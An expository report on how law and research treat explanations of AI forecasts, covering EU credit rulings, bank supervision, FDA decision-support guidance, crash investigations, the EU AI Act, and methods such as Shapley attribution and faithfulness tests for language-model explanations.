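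The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes its ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A firm that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

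Suppose a scoring firm's pass mark is 500 and an applicant scores 480. A US lender might give "income" as the reason. Following the court's suggestion, a European firm might instead write that a monthly income of €1,900, rather than the recorded €1,600, would have raised the score to 505. The applicant can check the €1,600 against a payslip and see that correcting it would matter. The court only suggested this content and did not prescribe a method for finding such alternatives.

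The ruling also requires a firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret to give that part to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically exclude the right whenever a trade secret is involved. The court left the dispute itself for the Austrian courts to decide.

The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A loan officer's decision may still fall outside the rule if the officer gives the score only modest weight.

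### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors are concerned mainly with whether a model's errors could damage the bank, and less with any one applicant. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute reviewed the rules on model risk and found that many guidelines never mention explainability. It is implicit in requirements that banks document their models, have them independently reviewed and monitor them in use. A reviewer who cannot tell why a model forecasts more defaults in one region will struggle to judge whether the model will keep working.

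Bank supervisors require information about the system, so a bank could satisfy a credit applicant with one accurate sentence and still fail a supervisor's review. That sentence would reveal little about how the model behaves in a recession. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect banks to have difficulty meeting the existing guidelines when they use complex models, especially models bought from an outside company.

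### Whether a clinician can check a recommendation

In US law, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether its recommendations can be explained. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One statutory condition, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. This is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. Failing the condition does not make software illegal, but the FDA then regulates it as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

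A program for pneumonia patients might recommend an antibiotic and display the relevant guideline, the patient's allergies and the laboratory results that support the choice. A doctor can compare each of these with the patient's record, so the program has a reasonable chance of passing the test. A program that displays only "31% risk of deterioration" gives the doctor almost nothing to review.

Neither program shows the doctor what happened inside the model. A language model might even have chosen the antibiotic for some other reason and found the guideline afterwards. The doctor could still check whether the guideline supports the recommendation, which seems to be the kind of review the law refers to. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language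 how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review also lists limitations and patient-specific information. Most of this information is about the system, and the clinician adds knowledge of the case.

The FDA published its current guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a replacement version on January 29. Hooper Lundy reports that software could previously qualify only if it offered a list of treatments, but under the new guidance the FDA will tolerate a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

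The guidance is stricter about urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that software for time-critical decisions may fail the independent-review test because the professional may not have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to another National Law Review article. A forecast of a patient's risk over the next month leaves time for review, but a warning that someone may stop breathing within minutes probably does not. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical, and that the guidance does not address AI.

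This treatment of urgency is sensible, since an explanation that nobody has time to read cannot protect a patient. However, the test is based on what the software is intended to make possible, not on whether clinicians catch errors, and the experiments on clinicians suggest that they often do not.

### What investigators can learn after a crash

Most reporting rules for automated cars require a record of what happened. In the United States, companies have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021. The version of NHTSA's order that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days to report the most serious ones. A report covers details such as the location, the injuries and the car's speed, and includes a narrative of the crash, but companies need not explain why the software chose its path. The federal standard for event data recorders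 covers physical measurements such as speed and braking. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to automated lane keeping, requires a record of when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps establish who was in control.

A software recall in December 2025 shows the limits of such evidence. In October, NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after a video showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

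Cameras on the buses could show that the cars had passed while children might be crossing, and the number of cases made an isolated sensor failure unlikely. But the video could not show whether the software failed to detect the flashing lights or detected them and wrongly predicted that the bus was about to leave. These faults would need different repairs. The school district also said that at least five of the incidents happened after Waymo had told it about a software update meant to fix the problem. Either the update had not worked as intended or Waymo had not fully understood the fault, even though it had far better access to the software than any outside investigator. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, began its own inquiry.

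Investigators can sometimes find much more, as they did after an older crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict where she was heading. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

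Investigators could reconstruct this because the software recognized objects and predicted their movement in separate stages, and recorded the results of both. A vision-language-action model may go from camera images to a path without producing a list of objects. Even if its logs kept every image and every planned position, investigators might not be able to tell what the model had identified Herzberg as.

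Once a company decides that its cars have a safety defect, American law requires a recall report that describes the defect and the remedy. The report explains a fault shared by a whole fleet, but it need not establish why each car acted as it did on each occasion.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to all three fields in different ways. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices and motor vehicles. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and the organization that uses it, such as a bank, the deployer.

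*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a credit model's log could record the time, the input and the score without giving any reason for the score.

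Article 13 covers what providers must tell deployers. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that the instructions can omit this last item if the system has no such ability, though the provider would still have to make the output interpretable in some other way. Providers owe this information to the bank or hospital using the system, so an applicant or patient receives nothing directly.

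Article 86 comes closest to the lending rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system if a decision based on its output affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision.

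The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems listed in Annex III. It covers a refused borrower, but not someone hit by an automated car, and generally not a patient when the forecast comes from a medical device that is high-risk only under Annex I. Article 86 also excludes Annex III's critical infrastructure systems, including those used to manage road traffic. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc published an argument that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

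*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, interprets Article 86 more generously. BEUC wants explanations to give people enough information to recognize a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain about it. It also wants deployers to offer explanations without being asked. Article 86 does not plainly require either, which is presumably why BEUC is asking for official guidelines.

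Little of this is enforceable yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 12 and 13 and the other main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Legislators said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late.

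Cars remain a special case even after 2028 because most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to vehicles. The amending law says that vehicle legislation and similar product laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Those articles cover logs and transparency, but the right in Article 86 is not included.

It is harder to tell when Article 86 takes effect. The amending law does not postpone it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, so read literally, the right already exists. But a refused borrower probably could not enforce it before December 2027, because the provisions that define which systems are high-risk are postponed until then.

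Some borrowers may have to wait longer. The high-risk rules will apply to systems on the market before the new date only after a significant change in their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model without following these rules, as long as the design didn't change significantly. That may be difficult with a large pretrained model that its developer frequently replaces.

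### Do some duties ask for too much?

One objection to any duty to explain an individual outcome is that present methods cannot reliably find the reason for it. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes several difficulties. There is no standard way to evaluate explanation methods, so it is hard to decide which of several explanations is true. Explaining a model with billions of parameters in real time is challenging because it takes so much computing power. Small changes to a language model's input can greatly change its output, so its explanations may not be stable.

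This is a serious problem for Regulation B, the GDPR right and Article 86, which all entitle a person to reasons for a particular decision. It matters much less for Articles 12 and 13 or for bank supervision, where many of the requirements concern records and documentation. The FDA's test falls in between, since it concerns a single recommendation but a clinician can review the medical evidence without knowing how the model used it. The problem doesn't affect crash reporting, because companies don't have to explain the car's choice or describe how its software works in general.

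The CFPB said in 2022 that a lender's inability to identify its reasons does not excuse it from giving them. Lenders can meet this requirement because they do not have to use a model they cannot explain. The CFPB's position is most convincing where an interpretable model would be nearly as accurate.

The EU court's approach is easier to satisfy. A firm can often find out how a different income would have changed a score by rerunning the model with that income, without interpreting the model's hidden states. This works best when the model always returns the same score for the same input. If a language model's answers vary between runs, the firm would have to separate the effect of income from chance. Even when correct, the answer covers only the changes the firm tried.

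Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are the most willing to accept that explanations will remain imperfect. They suggest that supervisors may need to allow models that are hard to explain but perform better, provided banks manage the risks. Where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could restrict the model to certain kinds of loans or set a floor on the capital. If a standard formula required €100 million and the floor were 70%, the bank would have to hold at least €70 million, however low the model's forecast of losses. The floor limits the damage from a bad forecast without anyone having to explain the forecast, but it would not help a loan applicant whom the same model had wrongly refused.

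## What is explained, by what, and how

Many of these rules require reasons without defining what counts as a reason. Suppose a 74-year-old woman is about to go home after hospital treatment for heart failure, and a large pretrained model predicts a 30% chance that she will be readmitted within 30 days. Her nurse, the hospital's data team and the woman herself might each ask why, and they could get different answers that are all true.

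Anyone who wants an explanation has to choose three separate things: a target, an explaining factor and a method. A hospital that asks a supplier for "explainable AI" has not specified any of them. The target is what they want explained, such as a single forecast or the model's behavior across all patients. The explaining factor is what the explanation cites, such as a test result or the training data. The method is the procedure for finding the explanation.

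### Five true answers to "why 30%?"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that for patients like her the model behaves as if it were adding percentage points:

forecast = 10 + 14 (two admissions in the past year) + 10 (a poor kidney test) − 4 (a follow-up visit already booked) = 30

Few large models behave this simply, but even here the question has several correct answers.

| Answer | What it cites | How someone could find it | Who could use it |
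|---|---|---|---|
| With a normal kidney test, the forecast would have been 20% | An input | Change the test result and rerun the model | A doctor, who can repeat the test |
| The software found a letter about her two earlier admissions, and without it the forecast would have been 16% | A retrieved document | Remove the letter and rerun | The patient, who knows whether the letter is right |
| Two admissions in a year suggest that her heart failure is poorly controlled | The model's stated reasons | Ask the model | A nurse planning her care, if these are the real reasons |
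| Without the training records from one city hospital, the model would have given her 22% | Training data | Retrain without those records | The data team, deciding whether the model suits their patients |
| A hidden state that tracks severity of illness is high, and lowering it lowers the forecast | A hidden state | Intervene inside the network | A developer repairing the model |

The answers are compatible because they describe different parts of one process. The letter supplied the admissions, the admissions raised the hidden state, the hidden state raised the forecast, and training had set up the network to respond that way.

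*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats explaining an output by inputs, by training examples or by parts of the network as versions of one mathematical problem. In each version, a method scores every item for its influence on that output. But it makes no sense to add scores from different versions. The 10 points for the kidney test and the 8 points for the city hospital's records may overlap, because the network may have learned from those records to react to poor kidney tests.

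Some plausible explanations of a forecast are false because they cite information the model never received. *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for clinical forecasting, includes a template for asking a language model about readmission. The template covers the patient's age, gender, type of admission, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and early test results, but not their life at home. If a patient's daughter has moved in to look after her, that may well affect whether she returns to hospital, but it cannot explain a forecast based on this template.

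### Choosing the target

Researchers call an explanation of one forecast local, and an explanation of how the model behaves in general global. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, Hou, Fang and Wang (2026) found a global pattern that could easily have influenced a forecast like the woman's. They used language models to forecast readmission within 15 days. One copy of a large model compared the patient with a similar past patient who had been readmitted, a second copy compared the patient with one who had not, and another model turned their comments into a probability.

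When a small model did this last step, its forecasts tended to rise with the number of conditions on the patient's record, even among patients who did not return (a correlation of 0.39). The system flagged 94.5% of the patients who returned, but also about 96% of those who didn't. When a large model did the last step, its probabilities had almost no correlation with how much the other two had written. Hou and colleagues think the large model had little useful evidence and fell back on a typical rate. Comment length is a crude measure of evidence, so this is only a suggestion. The true answer to "why 30%?" may simply be "she has a long list of diagnoses" or "the model stayed near the average", but a pattern across many patients cannot establish which of these applies to her.

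Someone may instead want to know why a forecast changed, a common question in banking. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, discuss forecasts of credit losses that banks rerun with new loans and new economic scenarios. Suppose a bank's loans grow from €5 billion to €6 billion while the expected loss rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. Forecast losses rise from €100 million to €144 million. If an analyst updates the loans first, loan growth accounts for €20 million of the increase and the higher loss rate for €24 million. If the analyst updates the loss rate first, the two figures swap. Mei and Lin want a division that does not depend on this arbitrary order. One option is the Shapley value, which averages over all the orders. Sometimes the inputs are the same but the supplier has replaced the model. *Delta-Audit* (2025) handles this by subtracting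 each input's score under the old version from its score under the new one.

An explanation can also cover the model's confidence in its forecast. The 30% already reflects uncertainty about whether the woman will return, but the hospital may also want to know how far to trust that figure. If few patients in the training data resembled her, the range of reasonable forecasts might run from 15% to 50%. The reason for this wide range is the shortage of similar patients, not the kidney test that helps explain the 30%.

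None of this explains why patients return to hospital. Cancelling the woman's follow-up visit would change her forecast by 4 points, but her real risk might change by much more or not at all. The difference matters because readmission is hard to forecast, so even a perfect explanation may describe a mediocre forecast. Published models have AUCs of 0.65 to 0.83, according to *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026). *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) aims to explain the readmissions themselves, using a language model to read the notes of readmitted patients and look for modifiable gaps in care that caused their return.

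### Built-in and post-hoc methods

A built-in explanation comes from a structure that people can read directly, such as the formula for hospital beds. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a more recent example, which combines forecasts from several AI agents that each use different evidence. It weights the agents by their past accuracy, and calculates each one's contribution as

contribution = weight × (agent's forecast − last observed value)

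Suppose 100 beds are full today. One agent forecasts 110 and has a weight of 0.6, and another forecasts 95 and has a weight of 0.4. Their contributions are +6 and −2, so the combined forecast is 104. These contributions explain the last step exactly, but they don't explain why the first agent forecast 110. *FACTS-MAS* also warns against treating the weights as causal effects, since an agent can have a low weight because another agent already covers the same evidence.

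Post-hoc methods explain a forecast after the model has made it. A user can change the inputs and rerun the model, fit a surrogate to imitate it, or ask it for reasons. Someone with access to the hidden states can also alter them. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, summarize the usual trade-off: post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged but may miss its true rationale, while building explanations into a model can reduce its accuracy.

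Choosing a method leaves the other two choices open. A surrogate can approximate the model for patients like the woman or for all patients, and an intervention can explain a single forecast or reveal a general fault in the model.

### Why 30% rather than 10%?

A nurse who asks about the 30% was probably expecting a different number. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation. It concludes that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil.

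If the nurse expected 10%, the starting figure in the formula, the explanation is that the earlier admissions and the kidney test added 24 points and the booked visit took off 4. If she expected 34%, the booked visit alone explains the difference. She might instead be comparing the woman with a man in the next bed, whose forecast is 16%. He has the same kidney result and a visit booked, but no earlier admissions, so the admissions explain the whole difference. If the woman's own forecast was 20% yesterday, before the kidney result arrived, only the kidney test explains the rise.

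A contrastive question asks why a model made different forecasts for two cases, so a good answer has to cite something that differs between them. For example, a patient's age of 74 doesn't explain why her forecast differs from that of the man in the next bed if he is also 74. Contrastive questions are easier to answer than a plain "why?" because the explanation can leave out everything the cases share. This is useful for large models, where a complete explanation might be endless.

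Someone has to choose the foil, but people often leave it unstated. In lending, as the Regulation B example showed, a different comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) measures how often this happens. It compares simulated refused applicants with approved applicants within a certain score range, and then with only those in that range whom the model treats most similarly. Changing the comparison group changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. Both comparisons accounted correctly for the difference in scores, and nothing in the model could determine which one the lender should use. A lender that gives reasons should therefore also state whom it compared the applicant with.

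Miller probably goes too far when he writes that people request only contrastive explanations. He mentions the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who think some questions have no foil and come from simple curiosity about how something happened. A developer tracing a fault may also want the full chain of events. When explaining a forecast to a nurse or a loan applicant, though, asking "what did you expect?" seems a good way to begin.

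*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes a foil, which is a different outcome (such as 10%), from a counterfactual, which changes the input (such as giving the woman a normal kidney test).

### Looking out of the model and into it

In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik matches questions to the people who ask them. He borrows his scheme from David Marr, who studied how the brain processes vision.

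- What does the model do? The answer describes which outputs follow from which inputs, for example that a poor kidney test adds 10 points. A clerk who enters the records needs little more than this.
- Why does it do that? Zednik means something specific here: which pattern in the world the model's behavior tracks. Perhaps patients with failing kidneys really do return more often. Doctors, patients and regulators mostly need this kind of answer.
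- How does it do it? The answer describes the steps between input and output, which developers need in order to change them.
- Where does it happen? This usually concerns engineers who maintain the hardware, but a patient may also care which country her data is in.

Zednik points out that answering a why-question requires people to look at the world rather than inside the model. For example, a graph could show the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, but to learn why the model had that rule, the researchers had to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Zednik thinks people can use a map of the most influential inputs to answer a why-question if they recognize what it highlights. But they then supply much of the answer themselves and may get it wrong.

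In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge people can have about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program follows as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. Creel argues that people can have any of these without the others. For example, being able to trace every calculation in a neural network does not provide functional transparency.

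Run transparency is easy to overlook. Suppose the laboratory reported the woman's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, as 88 micromoles per liter, which is normal. But the software was set up for milligrams per deciliter, in which a normal value is about 1, so it treated her result as very poor and added 10 points. "Because of a poor kidney test" would correctly explain the forecast, even though her kidneys are fine. A record of what the network received that day would reveal the mistake, but studying the network would not.

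### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the paper's example, a judge sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that had nothing to do with the forecast.

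In *ReMedi*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated explanations that were probably plausible but unfaithful, and trained a model on them to forecast readmission. When the model got a past case wrong, they gave it the true outcome as a hint and had it try again. They kept reasoning that led to the right answer, unless it mentioned the hint. The remaining explanations could read like sound clinical judgment while omitting what had most likely changed the answer. The trained model gets no hints about new patients, so this does not prove that its later explanations are unfaithful. But its training favored reasons that fit the outcome, whether or not those reasons had produced the model's answer.

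Cao and colleagues also checked 80 readmission cases by hand to see whether the written reasoning pointed to the same outcome as the forecast. It did in 92.5% of cases for their model and 60% for an earlier one. A mismatch is evidence against the reasoning's faithfulness, but a match is only weak evidence for it, because a model could reach its forecast some other way and then write reasons to fit.

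Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but not plausible. For example, "She has 23 recorded conditions" might correctly explain a forecast from the small model that Hou and colleagues tested. But a doctor who sees that the 23 include hay fever and a healed wrist would find it a poor reason to expect her to return.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would never describe what the model did. The experiments on radiologists and other clinicians therefore tested whether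 explanations were useful, not whether they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test built-in explanations just as strictly. Researchers had treated attention weights as readable by design until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Researchers disagree to some extent about whether plausibility is worth pursuing for its own sake. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it leads people to act well. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) concludes that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. The second view seems right for medicine and lending, because people readily follow wrong advice that looks well supported. Developers who want to be persuasive can instead offer a justification, giving reasons why a decision is good without claiming to describe how the model reached it.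 For example, they can show a treatment guideline next to a recommended antibiotic.

### Can older methods be adapted?

In their 2024 survey, Ye and colleagues claim that explanation methods for other AI models "can be adapted to these large models" because large models, although far more complex, are still black boxes. This argument has some merit, since a method that only changes inputs and observes outputs does not depend on what is inside the model.

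The studies that Ye and colleagues review offer little support, however. They found one global explanation, a comparison of attention in an adapted language model to principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data. Most of the local explanations came from asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for reasons, which is not an adaptation of an older method. Ye and colleagues report that the reasons in one study were persuasive, but that is evidence only that they were plausible. The clearest adaptation was for TEMPO, a forecaster built on the language model GPT-2. Its developers fitted an additive model to the forecasts to measure how much the trend, the seasonal pattern and the remainder each contributed.

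The claim is easier to test if "can be adapted" means that a method gives faithful explanations of a large model at a reasonable cost. That requires at least five things:

1. The target must be well defined. The woman's 30% is a single number. A forecast with nine quantiles for each of the next 12 days has 108, and what explains tomorrow's median may not explain the highest quantile next week.
2. The inputs must mean something to the person who gets the explanation, and must still make sense after the method changes them. A kidney test usually passes. Part of a word or a patch of 32 measurements may not, and deleting one can create a record unlike anything in the training data.
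3. The necessary runs must be affordable. If a method needs 1,000 altered copies of a patient's record, a fast model might finish in seconds. A pipeline that searches for information for three minutes each time would take 50 hours if it ran them one after another.
4. The outputs must be stable, or the user must be able to average out the noise. Suppose repeated forecasts for the same record have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, enough to hide a real effect of 5 points. Averaging 50 runs of each version reduces it to 0.8.
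5. There must be a test of faithfulness that does not depend on whether people like the explanation.

A method that meets only the first four conditions can still produce a neat, repeatable and false explanation.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare with, so researchers use indirect tests. In one, they check whether removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest changes the forecast more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. A correct explanation can fail this test. For example, if the woman's record also contains a diagnosis of kidney disease, deleting her test result may change the forecast little, even though the model used it. Another test checks whether a surrogate gives the same forecasts as the model, but two models can both arrive at 30% in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with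 Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests can lead to different conclusions depending on the task and the model, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input, rather than classing it as faithful or unfaithful, because almost any method will fail somewhere. For example, if a method correctly predicted the effect of changing an input in 95 of 100 trials for patients with ordinary records, but in only 60 of 100 for patients with rare diseases, a hospital could use its explanations for the first group and refuse to show them for the second.

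## Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution gives every input a score for how much it raised or lowered a forecast. The best-known way to calculate the scores, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how a team could share its winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee applied his solution to AI models. SHAP needs only altered inputs and the resulting forecasts, so if Ye and colleagues are right that older methods can be adapted to large models, it should be one of the easiest to adapt.

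### An example with two inputs

In an invented example, a bank's model gives an applicant with a low income and one missed payment a 40% chance of default. It gives a typical applicant, with an average income and no missed payments, a 10% chance, leaving a difference of 30 percentage points to explain. The bank also runs the model for an applicant with a low income and no missed payments, and for one with an average income and one missed payment.

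| Income | Missed payment | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No | 10% |
| Low | No | 16% |
| Average | Yes | 20% |
| Low | Yes | 40% |

If the bank changes the income first, the low income adds 6 points and the missed payment then adds 24. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 10 and the low income adds 20. As in the earlier example of credit losses, the Shapley value averages each contribution over all the orders. Income gets (6 + 20) / 2 = 13 points and the missed payment gets (24 + 10) / 2 = 17, for a total of 30.

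For n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The model returns the forecast v(S) when given the applicant's values for the inputs in S and typical values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and the fraction is 1/2 in both cases.

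*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) relies on three properties of this division. The scores add up to the difference between the forecast and the starting point, inputs that always have the same effect get the same score, and an input that never changes the forecast gets zero.

The typical values that replace "missing" inputs are called the background, and they serve as Miller's foil. If the bank compares the applicant with someone on an average income who has also missed a payment, the missed payment scores 0 and her income scores 20.

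### The cost of one explanation

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for language models that forecast loan repayment from 21 inputs. Each input can take either the applicant's value or a background value, so an exact calculation needs a forecast for each of 2²¹ = 2,097,152 combinations. At one second per forecast, that would take 24 days for one applicant. Averaging over five background applicants would take four months.

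They sampled some of the orders instead. The software starts with a background applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, in random order. With 21 inputs, this produces 22 versions, from none swapped to all swapped. They used four orders and five background profiles, so the cost is

4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls per applicant

or 110,000 for the 250 applicants they explained. An older sampling method would have needed about 2,205 calls per applicant. In a follow-up with four language models and three datasets, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, put the total at roughly 1.32 million calls. These figures may be too low. Both papers also say that the software makes about 42 evaluations per order, which would give 840 calls per applicant.

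A bank can reasonably run 440 calls to a small model on its own hardware, but the search pipeline from the previous section, at three minutes per forecast, would need 22 hours for the same number. Naudot and colleagues expect a similar problem with models that write a long chain of thought before each answer. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes one way to reduce the computation. If all the versions of a prompt begin with the same text, the software can process that text once and reuse the result. This helps most when the shared text is long and the inputs that change come at the end.

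Sampling also makes the scores less precise. If the bank drew four orders at random in the two-input example, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that income came first every time and scored 6 points instead of 13. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP, the older sampling method, matches the exact Shapley values only as the number of samples grows without limit, and that with few samples its scores can lack some of the guaranteed properties that make Shapley values attractive.

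### Scores that do not add up

Many language models give different answers to the same prompt, and Naudot and colleagues prove that the scores then need not add up to the forecast. The two scores in the bank's example are

income = ½ [v(income) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(payment)]

payment = ½ [v(payment) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(income)]

In the total, v(income) and v(payment) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave v(both) − v(neither), which is 30. But if the software queries the model again each time it needs a value, the two copies of v(income) are separate draws. Suppose the model returns 16% the first time and 19% the second. Income still gets 13 points, but the missed payment gets 15.5, and the total is only 28.5. With more inputs, many more pairs may fail to cancel.

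Storing the model's first answer for each subset and reusing it, known as caching, fixes the sum and saves calls. But the scores still depend on which answer came first. If the stored value of v(income) is 16, the scores are 13 and 17. If it is 19, they are 14.5 and 15.5. Both pairs add up to 30, so checking the total would not reveal that the split depends partly on chance. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use. A bank could store the average of many answers for each subset, but using 50 answers per subset would increase the number of calls from 440 to 22,000.

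They also tested methods that take less computation on GPT-4.1 mini, which they asked to name a patient's likely disease from a list of symptoms. One method calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighboring inputs and leaves everything outside it unchanged. It was much faster when there were many symptoms, but it doesn't guarantee that the values add up to the true total, even when the model's answers are fixed. In one example they constructed, the true total is 2, but the window method's values add up to only 1.25.

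In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by changing the forecast. They ask a language model for probabilities with and without each factor, calculate the scores in log-odds, and add them to a base rate to obtain a new forecast. One example compares an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has hypertension and heart disease with a healthy 40-year-old man who has never smoked. Her hypertension adds 1.64 to the log-odds of a stroke, her age 1.17, smoking 0.85 and heart disease 0.66, while being female subtracts 0.08. With a base rate of 1%, these scores give her a 41% risk of a stroke.

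These scores add up to 41% because that figure was calculated by adding them. They do not explain what the model would have answered if asked directly. For one hospital patient, the model's direct answer was a 35% risk of readmission, while the rebuilt forecast was 79%. A hospital could reasonably use the rebuilt forecast, which was about as accurate as direct answers on readmission and sometimes more accurate on other tasks. It would then know exactly how the final forecast was added up, but not why the model gave the answers that went into it.

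### Cases that could not exist

Most of the 440 model calls in the loan study concern made-up applicants, created by mixing a real applicant with a background profile. Some of these combinations could not occur in reality. LendingClub, whose loans the researchers used, grades loans from A1 (safest) to G5 (riskiest), and riskier loans normally carry higher interest, but mixing can produce an A1 loan at 25% interest. The model still returns a forecast for such a loan, but that forecast is weak evidence of how the model treats real loans.

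Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe the two usual ways to fill in missing values. One draws them from the whole population, which can create impossible loans. The other draws them only from cases that match the known values, so an applicant with a high interest rate also gets a poor grade. The second method keeps the loans realistic, but it can credit an input that the model ignores. If a model uses only the grade, the interest rate will still get a score because it helps to predict the grade.

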